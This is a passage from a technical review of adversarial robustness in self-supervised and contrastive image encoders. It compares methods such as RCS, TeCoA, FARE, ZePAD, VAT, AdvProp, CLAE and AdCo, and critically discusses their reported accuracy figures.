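If pretraining without labels can match supervised training, the two may produce similar encoders. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, compared ResNet-50 networks trained with a supervised loss, a contrastive loss that uses labels, and SimCLR's contrastive loss. Their measure of similarity between layers is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the outputs of two layers for the same images, one row per image, with each column centred on zero. In its simplest form,

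$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\, \|Y^\top Y\|_F} ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if the layers arrange the images in the same way, apart from rotation and overall scale, and 0 if the arrangements are unrelated.

In ordinary networks, clean and perturbed images had very different representations, especially near the output. Adversarial training made these representations much more alike under all three losses. It also made networks trained with different losses resemble one another. Training with a larger perturbation budget made the representations of clean and perturbed images even more alike, mainly in the later layers.

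The adversarially trained SimCLR encoder still differed from the others in its middle layers, where the similarity between clean and perturbed images dropped. Adversarially fine-tuning the whole network with labels reduced this drop and improved robustness, and Ghofrani and colleagues suggest that the drop may explain the encoder's lower robustness. Fine-tuning changes every layer at once, so their experiment can't confirm this. They also pretrained for only 200 passes through the data, a fifth as many as RoCL and DYNACL used, and longer pretraining might have reduced the drop without labels.

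### A bound on robustness in later tasks

Zou and Liu (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Contrastive Learning*, prove that a low adversarial contrastive loss leads to a low adversarial loss in later classification tasks. The proof makes several assumptions:

- Every image belongs to a hidden class. The two images of a positive pair are independent draws from one class, and negatives are random draws from all classes.
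- The loss $\ell$ is convex and bounded. It depends on how much more similar the image is to its positive than to its negative.
- The attacker perturbs only the image itself, and not its positive or negative.
- The classifier uses the average representation of each class as its weight vector, and the result is an average over many possible tasks.

For one negative per image, let $q$ be the probability that two randomly drawn classes are the same. With high probability,

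$$R_{\text{class}} \;\le\; \frac{R_{\text{con}} - q\,\ell(0)}{1 - q} + \frac{G}{1 - q} ,$$

where $R_{\text{con}}$ is the expected adversarial contrastive loss and $R_{\text{class}}$ is the average adversarial loss on tasks with two classes. The term $G$ covers the error from using a limited training set. It shrinks as the number of training examples grows, and it is larger for more flexible types of encoder.

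Suppose there are ten equally common classes, so $q = 0.1$, and the loss is $\log_2(1 + e^{-v})$, where $v$ is the difference in similarity. Then $\ell(0) = 1$. If $R_{\text{con}}$ is 0.5 and $G$ is negligible, $R_{\text{class}}$ is at most $0.4/0.9$, or about 0.44. Each misclassified image has a loss of at least 1, so at most 44% of the attacked images are misclassified. This guarantee is weak, since guessing between two classes would give a 50% error rate.

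The most important assumption is that a positive pair consists of two separate photographs of the same kind of thing, such as cats. In practice, it consists of two views of one photograph. Strong augmentation has to make up for that difference, and Luo and colleagues attribute the lower robustness to this augmentation. The bound also doesn't compare pretraining with supervised training, so it can't explain the gap between them.

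### Newer methods and a higher standard

Some newer work uses weaker tests than the studies from 2022 to 2024. In *C-LEAD*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sur (2025) pull each image's representation towards those of two perturbed copies, one made with PGD and one with the Carlini and Wagner attack. They call contrastive learning for adversarial defence "a previously unexplored area", although RoCL and ACL had explored it five years earlier. They report 68.67% accuracy under PGD for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, which would be exceptionally high if confirmed.

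The robustness that Ghosh and colleagues report probably wouldn't hold up under AutoAttack, for which they give no results. Their ResNet-34 has 61.01% accuracy under PGD, an iterative attack, but only 53.23% under FGSM, a one-step attack. It is a standard warning sign when a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. Their PGD attack also leaves an undefended ResNet-18 with 12.60% accuracy, while other researchers reduce the accuracy of such networks to almost zero. Their PGD attack therefore seems too weak to measure robustness.

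*An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) tests whether comparing many small patches of an image, instead of two crops, makes an encoder robust without adversarial training. This can improve clean accuracy, but the encoder, like SimCLR's, remains vulnerable to PGD attacks.

Supervised training has meanwhile improved well beyond the baselines in these comparisons. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines adversarial training on generated images with representations from a diffusion model. A WideResNet-28-10 trained this way has 67.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack and 93.17% on clean images. The same training without the diffusion representations gives 67.31% under AutoAttack, so they add only about half a point.

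That is 16 points more than ProFeAT reaches with a somewhat larger network. The comparison is uneven because DYNACL, DeACL and ProFeAT used only the original CIFAR-10 training images. Generated images would suit these methods well, since their pretraining doesn't need labels.

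## Does the robustness carry over to new tasks, larger datasets and image-text models?

Robust pretraining makes most sense if many people can reuse the encoder. One organisation could run the attacks once during pretraining, and everyone else would only need to train a small classifier on their own clean images. But researchers tested most of the encoders described so far on the same dataset they were trained on. Some robustness carries over when the task changes, though it usually drops more than clean accuracy does.

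### Between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Kim and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with RoCL, their label-free method, and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 73.93% on clean images and 18.62% under attack, compared with 83.71% and 40.27% for a RoCL encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10. Changing the pretraining images lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points and robust accuracy by more than half, leaving it not far above the 10% expected from guessing.

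In the other direction, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 45.84% and robust accuracy was 15.33%. That robust accuracy is about 11 points, or two-fifths, lower than the 26.27% RoCL reached when pretrained on CIFAR-100 itself.

The missing labels don't seem to be why robust accuracy is low after transfer. Kim and colleagues cite earlier results for a larger network trained adversarially with labels on the first dataset and then moved to the second. Its robust accuracy was 17.70% on CIFAR-10 and 11.63% on CIFAR-100, both slightly lower than RoCL's. More likely, the new classifier uses whatever parts of the representation predict the new labels, and pretraining on other images may have left some of those parts easy to attack. RoCL's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 dropped sharply when other researchers replaced PGD with AutoAttack, so the transfer figures are probably too high as well.

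### Fewer images for ImageNet

An encoder for general use should learn from more varied photographs than the CIFAR collections contain. ImageNet is the obvious choice, but it has about 26 times as many training images as CIFAR-10. ACL, which trains on clean and perturbed pairs, took 32.7 hours on CIFAR-10 in the comparison by Luo and colleagues. At that rate, the same number of passes through ImageNet would take five weeks on the same graphics card, even with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Single-step attacks reduce the computation per image, but training time still grows with the number of images.

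Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, reduce the number of images instead. Their method, RCS, looks for a small subset that makes the encoder nearly as robust as the full collection would. It measures robustness without labels, as the largest change in an image's representation that a perturbation can cause:

$$D(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} d\big(h(x'),\, h(x)\big) .$$

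Here $h$ is the encoder with its projection head, and $d$ is a distance such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. ACL training on the ideal subset gives the smallest total $D$ on a small set of held-out unlabelled images.

Finding that subset exactly would take a full training run for every possible subset, so RCS replaces each run with a single weight update. Let $q_m$ be the gradient of the ACL loss on batch $m$, and $q_U$ the gradient of the total $D$ on the held-out images. Training on batch $m$ with step size $\eta$ moves the weights by $-\eta\, q_m$, which lowers the total $D$ by approximately

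$$\eta\; q_U \cdot q_m .$$

The most useful batch is therefore the one with the largest product $q_U \cdot q_m$. RCS builds the subset one batch at a time:

1. Compute $q_m$ for every batch of training images.
2. Attack the held-out images and compute $q_U$.
3. Add the batch with the largest $q_U \cdot q_m$ to the subset.
4. Update the weights with that batch's gradient, and return to step 2 until the subset is large enough.

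If CIFAR-10 is split into 98 batches and RCS keeps nine, there are more than a trillion possible selections, but this procedure needs only 98 gradients for the batches and nine for the held-out images.

Xu and colleagues prove that this greedy search can't do too badly, but the guarantee is loose. Rewritten in terms of the total $D$, it is

$$D_{\text{greedy}} \le \big(1 - e^{-\gamma}\big)\, D_{\text{best}} + e^{-\gamma}\, n\, \sigma ,$$

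where $n$ is the number of chosen images, $\sigma$ is a constant greater than 1, and $\gamma = 1/(2\sigma - 1)$. Since $\gamma$ is below 1, $e^{-\gamma}$ is above 0.37. With 5,000 chosen images, the last term is more than 1,800 even if the best subset would bring $D$ to zero. For 1,000 held-out images, that is an average divergence of 1.8 each, so the bound says little about how robust the encoder will be.

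The experiments are more informative. RCS made pretraining on CIFAR-10 about four times as fast for both ACL and DYNACL, which weakens the augmentation during training. Xu and colleagues then trained linear layers for CIFAR-100 and STL-10 on clean images and tested with AutoAttack. Encoders pretrained with RCS were always more robust than those pretrained on random subsets, so the selection rule helps. They describe the loss compared with pretraining on all the images as small.

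They also used RCS to pretrain on ImageNet, and believe they were the first to do so efficiently with adversarial contrastive learning (ACL). Pretraining at this scale still takes a lot of computation, because a fourfold saving does not offset a dataset 26 times as large. Another improvement to ACL, adversarial invariant regularisation, draws on ideas about causality. Xu and colleagues report that it achieved the best results of any such method at the time, but they give no evidence on whether it improves transfer in particular.

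### Robust fine-tuning with text

Fine-tuning an already trained encoder takes much less compute than adversarial pretraining. CLIP, which Radford and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a natural candidate for fine-tuning because many other systems use it. Like SimCLR, it learned by contrastive training, but each of its about 400 million positive pairs consists of an image and its caption instead of two views of one image. It therefore needed no class labels, although the captions often name what a picture shows.

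CLIP has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which produce vectors of the same length. It can sort images into classes that nobody trained it on, which researchers call zero-shot classification. The user writes a prompt $t_k$ for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

$$\arg\max_k \; \cos\big(\phi(x),\, \psi(t_k)\big) .$$

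These similarities act as logits, so the standard attacks work on them.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, describe a defence that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, called text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA). It takes labelled ImageNet photographs, keeps the prompts for the ImageNet classes fixed, and fine-tunes the image encoder on

$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_y))}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(\phi(z),\,\psi(t_k))}} ,$$

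where $y$ is the correct class. This is ordinary supervised adversarial training with the text vectors as the last layer.

Schlarmann and colleagues point out two weaknesses in TeCoA. First, it adjusts the encoder only in relation to the ImageNet prompts, so it can distort how images relate to any other text. They blame this for large losses in zero-shot accuracy on other datasets. Second, its loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors. A change in length can disrupt systems built on CLIP that use the vectors without scaling them to a common length.

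### Keeping the embeddings where they were

The alternative that Schlarmann and colleagues propose, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a copy of the original encoder, $\phi_{\text{org}}$, and fine-tunes the new one so that even the worst perturbation leaves an image's vector (its embedding) close to the original clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

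The clean image is one of the allowed values of $z$, so a low loss also means that clean images keep nearly the same vectors. Other systems can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. FARE resembles DeACL, in which a student encoder learns to match a fixed teacher, but FARE also preserves the length of the vectors.

A theorem connects this distance with zero-shot classification. For any text $t$,

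$$\big|\cos(\phi(x), \psi(t)) - \cos(\phi_{\text{org}}(x), \psi(t))\big| \le \min\!\left(\frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{org}}(x)\|_2},\, \frac{2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}\right) \big\|\phi(x) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x)\big\|_2 .$$

If the original vector has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. A class that led all the others by more than 0.2 therefore still has the highest similarity, but a class with a smaller lead might not. The same inequality holds for a perturbed image, because it depends only on the two vectors.

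To compare FARE fairly with TeCoA, Schlarmann and colleagues also ran it on ImageNet, without the labels. Two passes over the dataset, with ten attack steps per image, took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Adversarial pretraining with as many attack steps would take several times the computation of CLIP's original training.

They then put the new encoders into LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, two language models that receive images through CLIP, and changed nothing else. The table gives average scores on two captioning and two question-answering tasks. These are not percentages, because a caption score can exceed 100. The number after TeCoA or FARE is the budget used in fine-tuning.

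| Image encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 2/255 | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 2/255 | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 17.9 | 13.3 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 19.7 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 16.5 | 13.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 18.4 | 14.3 |

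This is good evidence that robustness can carry over to new tasks. Neither FARE nor TeCoA used captions or questions during fine-tuning, yet both protected the language models to some extent. FARE had the higher clean score in every comparison, by 5 to 10 points. It also scored higher under attack in every comparison except OpenFlamingo attacked at 4/255 after fine-tuning at 2/255.

The protection is still partial. With the more robust FARE encoder, LLaVA's average score fell by 60%, from 65.0 to 26.3, under an attack at 4/255. The attack was reasonably strong. It used 100 steps of APGD, one of the methods in AutoAttack, against several correct captions or answers, and then used more computation on the images where it had failed.

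Schlarmann and colleagues report that encoders fine-tuned at 4/255 resisted all attacks in their tests that tried to make the model produce a particular text, while those fine-tuned at 2/255 did not. In one example, a perturbed photograph of a busy street made LLaVA with the original CLIP tell the user to visit a web address. With an encoder fine-tuned at 4/255, by either method, LLaVA described the scene instead. Forcing a model to produce one exact sentence is much harder than making its caption worse, so this resistance is compatible with the large drops in the table.

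### A defence that claims to cost nothing

Both TeCoA and FARE lowered clean scores. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, claim to avoid this loss. They consider an attacker who downloads a public encoder and makes perturbations that should mislead any classifier built on it, whatever its task. Their method, ZePAD, combines three encoders:

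- Two are public encoders from different self-supervised methods, which the defender fine-tunes on perturbed images. A perturbation made for one should work less well on the other.
- The third is an encoder that the defender trains on clean local images with SimCLR. The attacker never sees it.

Each encoder has its own classifier, and ZePAD takes a weighted average of the classifiers' predictions. If $m$ is the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class, its weight is proportional to $m\, e^{3(m - 0.5)}$. When the three values of $m$ are 0.95, 0.6 and 0.5, the weights are about 74%, 16% and 10%, so a confident classifier largely determines the final prediction. Lei and colleagues expect the local encoder to be the most confident on clean images and the other two to be the most confident on perturbed ones.

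"Zero sacrifice" exaggerates how well ZePAD preserves clean accuracy. On familiar images, average clean accuracy barely changed. For 11 encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, it rose from 93.34% to 93.57% on CIFAR-10 and fell from 82.63% to 82.51% on STL-10. But it fell for 4 of the 11 encoders on CIFAR-10, by up to 3.8 points, and for 6 on STL-10. In a second set of tests, where the attacker knew both public encoders, clean accuracy was lower with ZePAD in 22 of 60 settings. These included all ten on CIFAR-10, where the average loss was 1.9 points and the largest was 6.3.

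The large gains in clean accuracy on other datasets seem to come mainly from the additional encoders rather than from adversarial fine-tuning. On SVHN, average clean accuracy rose from 66.4% to 94.6%, but the baseline was a single encoder pretrained on CIFAR-10, while ZePAD also included an encoder trained on SVHN. In a test with a DINO encoder and a dataset of animal photographs, the baseline had 85.0% clean accuracy, three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning had 90.8%, and full ZePAD had 91.7%. The additional encoders therefore accounted for 5.8 of the 6.7 points gained, and adversarial fine-tuning did not reduce clean accuracy in this setting.

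Lei and colleagues also tested reuse directly. They prepared ZePAD on CIFAR-10, then trained only the classifiers for other tasks. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, both as average percentages over the 11 encoders. GTSRB is a dataset of traffic sign images, and ImageNet20 is a small subset of ImageNet.

| Task | No defence | ZePAD prepared on the task's own images | ZePAD prepared on CIFAR-10 |
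|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 82.6 / 52.0 | 82.5 / 73.1 | 84.9 / 73.2 |
| Animals-10 | 88.5 / 54.2 | 98.1 / 88.5 | 92.1 / 73.9 |
| GTSRB | 79.2 / 17.2 | 94.5 / 74.9 | 83.3 / 55.0 |
| ImageNet20 | 63.1 / 33.2 | 73.4 / 62.5 | 65.3 / 51.3 |
| SVHN | 66.4 / 13.1 | 94.6 / 87.0 | 77.1 / 59.5 |

Reuse caused no loss of accuracy under attack on STL-10, whose classes are nearly the same as those of CIFAR-10. On the other four tasks, accuracy under attack fell by 11 to 28 points but stayed well above that of a model with no defence.

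These robust accuracies are not comparable with results under AutoAttack. The main attack adds a perturbation made on a public encoder, without using the local encoder or any of the classifiers. Even in the tests that Lei and colleagues call "white-box", the attacker knows only the two public encoders. An attacker with all three encoders and their classifiers could run PGD using the gradient of the weighted average, but Lei and colleagues report no such test. They argue that an attacker would struggle to guess which encoders a defender uses. This is a reason to expect fewer attacks, but it is not evidence of robustness.

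The attacks also had almost no effect on some of the older defences in the comparison. After fine-tuning with TRADES, one network had 50.5% accuracy on clean images and between 50.6% and 52.6% under five attacks. These attacks slightly raised its accuracy, so they did not expose its weaknesses. ZePAD's fine-tuning also looks less demanding than standard adversarial training, because it uses perturbed images made before fine-tuning starts and does not make new ones as the encoder changes.

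### A theorem about unseen tasks

None of these experiments settles whether a model must lose some robustness on a new task. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that it doesn't have to for one family of simple tasks. The model is a transformer that learns a new task in context, from $N$ labelled clean examples supplied with the input to classify, without changing its weights. It is pretrained on $T$ such tasks, and only the input to classify is perturbed.

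Each task has two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and an input has the form

$$x = y\, U a , \qquad a \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma) .$$

The vector $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which are the same in every task. Only the random rotation $U$, which may include a reflection, differs between tasks. The two classes form clouds of points on opposite sides of the origin, and the model has to infer their direction from the examples.

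The best classifier under an L2 attack is linear. If $\Sigma$ has variances $\lambda_i$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the weight of feature $i$, before rotation, is

$$w_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\lambda_i + \tau} ,$$

where $\tau$ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. Without an attack, the best weights are 1 and 20, because the second feature is weak but very reliable. With an L2 budget of 0.54, $\tau$ is about 1 and the weights become 0.5 and 0.2. The first classifier is right on 98.7% of clean inputs but only 0.5% of attacked ones, and the second on 86.0% and 69.2%. The robust classifier gives up the weak feature, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, and loses clean accuracy for the same reason.

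Kumano proves that an adversarially pretrained transformer approaches the best robust classifier on every task in the family, including tasks it has never seen. With high probability, its robust error exceeds the lowest possible error by at most a constant times

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \frac{1}{N} .$$

The result assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss, that the budget is smaller than the length of $\mu$, and that the transformer has enough layers. The transformer needs at most one layer for each distinct variance among the features that carry information, so two layers are enough for the example.

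Ordinary pretraining falls short by a fixed amount, even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless those features all have the same variance. If they do, the attack doesn't change which direction is best, so the ordinary classifier is also the most robust. The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial pretraining can also persist with unlimited data. Robustness also requires more examples from the new task. One example can be enough to come within a fixed distance of the best possible error on clean inputs, but the number needed to come equally close on attacked inputs grows with the square root of the number of features. Schmidt and colleagues had found a similar gap for ordinary training sets.

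In simulations with 100 features and 1,000 examples per task, the adversarially pretrained model had 94.0% clean and 77.6% robust accuracy, compared with 98.4% and 45.1% after ordinary pretraining.

Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with the usual attention mechanism on photographs, but these tests are still far from image networks. Each photograph was reduced to 256 or 512 numbers by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which pixel values vary most. Each task was to tell two classes apart from 50 examples of each, and none of the test classes had appeared in pretraining. On Caltech-256, a collection of photographs of objects, adversarial pretraining raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing between two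 classes, and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%.

The attack changed the 256 or 512 numbers instead of the pixels, but this kind of analysis preserves the length of a perturbation that lies in the directions it keeps, which limits how much this matters. It matters more that a fixed linear formula computed the features, whereas an image encoder learns its own through many layers, any of which an attacker can exploit. The theorem therefore covers how a model should weigh given features in a new task, but not how to learn robust features from pixels. It also assumes that every task is a rotated copy of the same problem, whereas moving from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 changes which features are useful and how much they vary.

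## Does adversarial augmentation improve accuracy on ordinary images?

Training on perturbed images can improve accuracy on ordinary ones, but usually by no more than two percentage points. Most methods also take extra computation, which researchers could spend on longer ordinary training instead. Qi and Shah argue that adversarial pretraining is commonly misunderstood as useful only for robustness, and that a harder pretraining task can also keep a network from relying on low-level features that are useless later. Using perturbed images to improve ordinary accuracy is an older idea than contrastive pretraining, and its best-documented successes used labels.

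### Virtual adversarial training

In *Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017) looked for the perturbation that most changes a classifier's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. This needs no label, so their method, VAT, can also train on unlabelled images. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{labelled}}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} D\big(p(x),\, p(x+r)\big)\Big] ,$$

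where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. TRADES has a term of the same form, but Miyato and colleagues wanted a classifier that makes fewer mistakes on clean images.

As in TRADES, the gradient of the divergence is zero at the clean image. For a small perturbation $r$, the divergence is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2} r^\top H r$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, so the worst perturbation lies along the direction in which the divergence curves most. VAT estimates this direction by taking a tiny step in a random direction $d$ and computing the gradient there, which is proportional to $Hd$. If the curvature is 10 in one direction and 1 in another, and $d$ lies halfway between them, the gradient points within 6 degrees of the more curved direction. One such step per image was enough in practice, so training takes at most about three times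 as much computation as ordinary training.

Miyato and colleagues also trained networks with random perturbations instead of adversarial ones, to test whether the direction matters. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, the test error was 6.67% for ordinary training, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with VAT. These differences are several times larger than the variation between runs. Random perturbations account for less than half of VAT's improvement over ordinary training, and choosing the adversarial direction accounts for the rest.

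The advantage was larger when labels were scarce. With 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and the other images unlabelled, the error was 18.56% with random perturbations and 14.87% with VAT. The second term penalizes the classifier when its predictions differ between similar images, so labels in effect spread from the labelled images to their neighbours.

### AdvProp on ImageNet

Before 2019, adversarial examples had improved accuracy in supervised training only on small datasets such as MNIST. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, extended this to ImageNet with a method called AdvProp. It attacks each batch with PGD and trains on both versions:

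$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] .$$

The network uses separate batch normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images, as in ACL, and only the layers for clean images at test time. The table shows accuracy on clean ImageNet images for four sizes of EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks that runs from B0, the smallest, to B7. The perturbation budgets are in brightness steps out of 255.

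| Network | Ordinary training (%) | AdvProp, budget 1 (%) | AdvProp, budget 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.3 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 81.7 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.7 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

The largest network gained 0.7 points of accuracy. The smallest gained 0.3 with the weakest attack and lost 0.2 with the strongest. Xie and colleagues suggest that a small network lacks the capacity to learn from strong perturbations.

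The gains were larger on unusual images. B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered but difficult photographs, and from 21.8% to 26.6% on images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings. Its average error on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images, measured relative to a reference network, fell from 59.4% to 52.9%.

The headline gains are slightly overstated, because Xie and colleagues chose the best of several attack strengths using the same images they used for the final score. They also don't report how much results varied between runs. The pattern is consistent across network sizes, though, and also appears in ResNets, with gains of 0.4 points for ResNet-50 and 0.8 for ResNet-200. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) re-implemented the method and gained 0.8 points with ResNet-50.

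### Why perturbed images can help

Training on perturbed images alone still lowered accuracy in these experiments, from 81.7% to 78.2% for EfficientNet-B3. Xie and colleagues attribute such losses to a mismatch in statistics between clean and perturbed images. AdvProp reduces this mismatch by training on both and normalising them separately.

Separate normalisation was essential for ResNets. When ordinary and adversarial images shared one set of normalisation values, ResNet-50 lost 3.2 points of accuracy and ResNet-200 lost 1.4. Separate normalisation made little difference to the largest EfficientNet, B7, which reached 85.1% with one set and 85.2% with two, both better than ordinary training. Earlier studies that found losses had allowed perturbations of up to 16 brightness steps and used less capable networks, so small perturbations and a strong network seem to matter as much as the normalisation.

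These gains are compatible with the theoretical conflict between accuracy and robustness, which applies to classifiers that have to withstand an attack. A network trained with AdvProp only has to classify clean images well. AdvProp discards the normalisation values for perturbed images before testing, and the ACL encoder lost nearly all its robustness when it used the values for clean images. The perturbed images act as a regulariser, making it harder for the network to fit peculiarities of the training images. Larger networks are more prone to such overfitting, which would explain why they gained more.

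With a budget of 4, each image takes five attack steps, then one training pass on the clean copy and one on the perturbed copy. This adds up to seven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. A budget of 1 requires three gradient computations. *Fast AdvProp* aims to reduce this extra computation while keeping the benefit.

### CLAE

Ho and Vasconcelos brought AdvProp's approach to contrastive learning, with the label-free attack that perturbs a whole batch of weight vectors together. Their method is called CLAE, for contrastive learning with adversarial examples. Each training step works as follows:

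1. Make two random views of every image in the batch, $x_i^p$ and $x_i^q$.
2. Use one step of FGSM to make a perturbed copy $x_i^r$ of each $x_i^q$.
3. Compute one contrastive loss for matching $x_i^q$ to $x_i^p$, and another for matching $x_i^q$ to $x_i^r$.
4. Update the encoder to lower the sum of the two, with separate normalisation for the perturbed copies.

The total loss is

$$\sum_i L_{\text{con}}(x_i^q, x_i^p) + \alpha \sum_i L_{\text{con}}(x_i^q, x_i^r) .$$

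With $\alpha = 1$, the two losses count equally. Accuracy changed little when $\alpha$ was anywhere between about 0.2 and 2.

The table compares CLAE with ordinary SimCLR, both with a ResNet-18 encoder and a linear classifier. CLAE's budget was 0.03, or about 8/255. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, and ImageNet-100 keeps 100 of the original classes.

| Dataset | SimCLR (%) | SimCLR with CLAE (%) |
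|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.27 ± 0.17 | 83.32 ± 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.79 ± 0.21 | 55.52 ± 0.30 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40.11 ± 0.34 | 41.62 ± 0.20 |
| ImageNet-100 | 61.7 ± 0.02 | 62.4 ± 0.02 |

The CIFAR-10 difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, so it isn't evidence of a gain. The gains on the other three datasets, 0.7 to 1.7 points, are much larger than that variation. The ImageNet-100 encoder also did better than SimCLR's on seven of eight other image collections, although some of those margins were within the variation between runs.

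Stronger attacks did not improve accuracy more. PGD improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 slightly less than FGSM did, and raising the perturbation budget from 0.03 to 0.07 lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Weak attacks are a serious flaw in robust training, but Ho and Vasconcelos say they wanted better representations, not resistance to attack, and the strongest attack need not be the most useful for that purpose.

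CLAE's benefit depended on network size, as AdvProp's did. Replacing ResNet-18 with the much deeper ResNet-101 improved CIFAR-100 accuracy by up to 5 points with CLAE and by at most 1 point without it.

Ho and Vasconcelos also present CLAE as more efficient than SimCLR, since it does about as well after 300 passes through the data as SimCLR does after 400, and better after 400 than SimCLR does after 500. But each CLAE pass takes roughly twice the computation. SimCLR processes two views per image in each step, while CLAE processes those two, a third view for the attack, and one perturbed copy. A comparison at equal computation would therefore match 400 passes of CLAE with about 800 of SimCLR.

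The baseline could also have been much better without an adversary. Kim and colleagues trained an ordinary SimCLR encoder on CIFAR-10, also a ResNet-18, and it reached 91.25%, eight points more than either figure in the table. It is unclear how much of CLAE's gain would remain with a baseline that strong.

Yuan's (2022) master's thesis, *Contrasting with adversarial examples improves self-supervised representation learning*, also treats a perturbed copy as a positive and reports better accuracy on later tasks.

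### Learned negatives and shifted vectors

Attacking pixels requires at least one extra pass through the encoder. *AdCo* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by training the negatives adversarially instead. MoCo replaces only the oldest vectors in its queue of negatives at each step, so many of the others no longer match the current encoder. AdCo keeps the same number of vectors, 65,536, but trains all of them to raise the contrastive loss while the encoder learns to lower it.

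If $q_i$ is the vector of view $i$ and $p(n_k \mid q_i)$ is the probability of matching it to negative $n_k$, the update is

$$n_k \leftarrow n_k + \frac{\eta}{\tau} \operatorname*{mean}_i \; p(n_k \mid q_i)\, q_i ,$$

after which AdCo rescales $n_k$ to length 1. A view that gives the negative a probability of 30% pulls it 30 times as strongly as a view that gives it 1%. Hu and colleagues have no proof that this contest between encoder and negatives settles down, but it did in their experiments.

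The table gives linear accuracy on ImageNet with a ResNet-50. SwAV and the last version of AdCo train on several crops of different sizes from each image.

| Method | 200 passes (%) | 800 passes (%) | Graphics-card hours per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 67.5 | 71.1 | 2.12 |
| AdCo | 68.6 | 72.8 | 2.26 |
| SwAV, several crops | 72.7 | 75.3 | 4.06 |
| AdCo, several crops | 73.2 | 75.7 | 4.39 |

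AdCo gained 1.1 points over MoCo v2 after 200 passes and 1.7 after 800, for 7% more time per pass. The lead did not shrink with longer training, so AdCo did more than speed up the early stages. Among the methods here with published computing requirements, AdCo gained the most for the computation it added, although the figures are reported without a spread and the two methods may differ in settings other than the negatives. Extra crops improved accuracy more than the adversary did. They added 4.6 points to AdCo after 200 passes but nearly doubled the time per pass, while AdCo led SwAV by only half a point.

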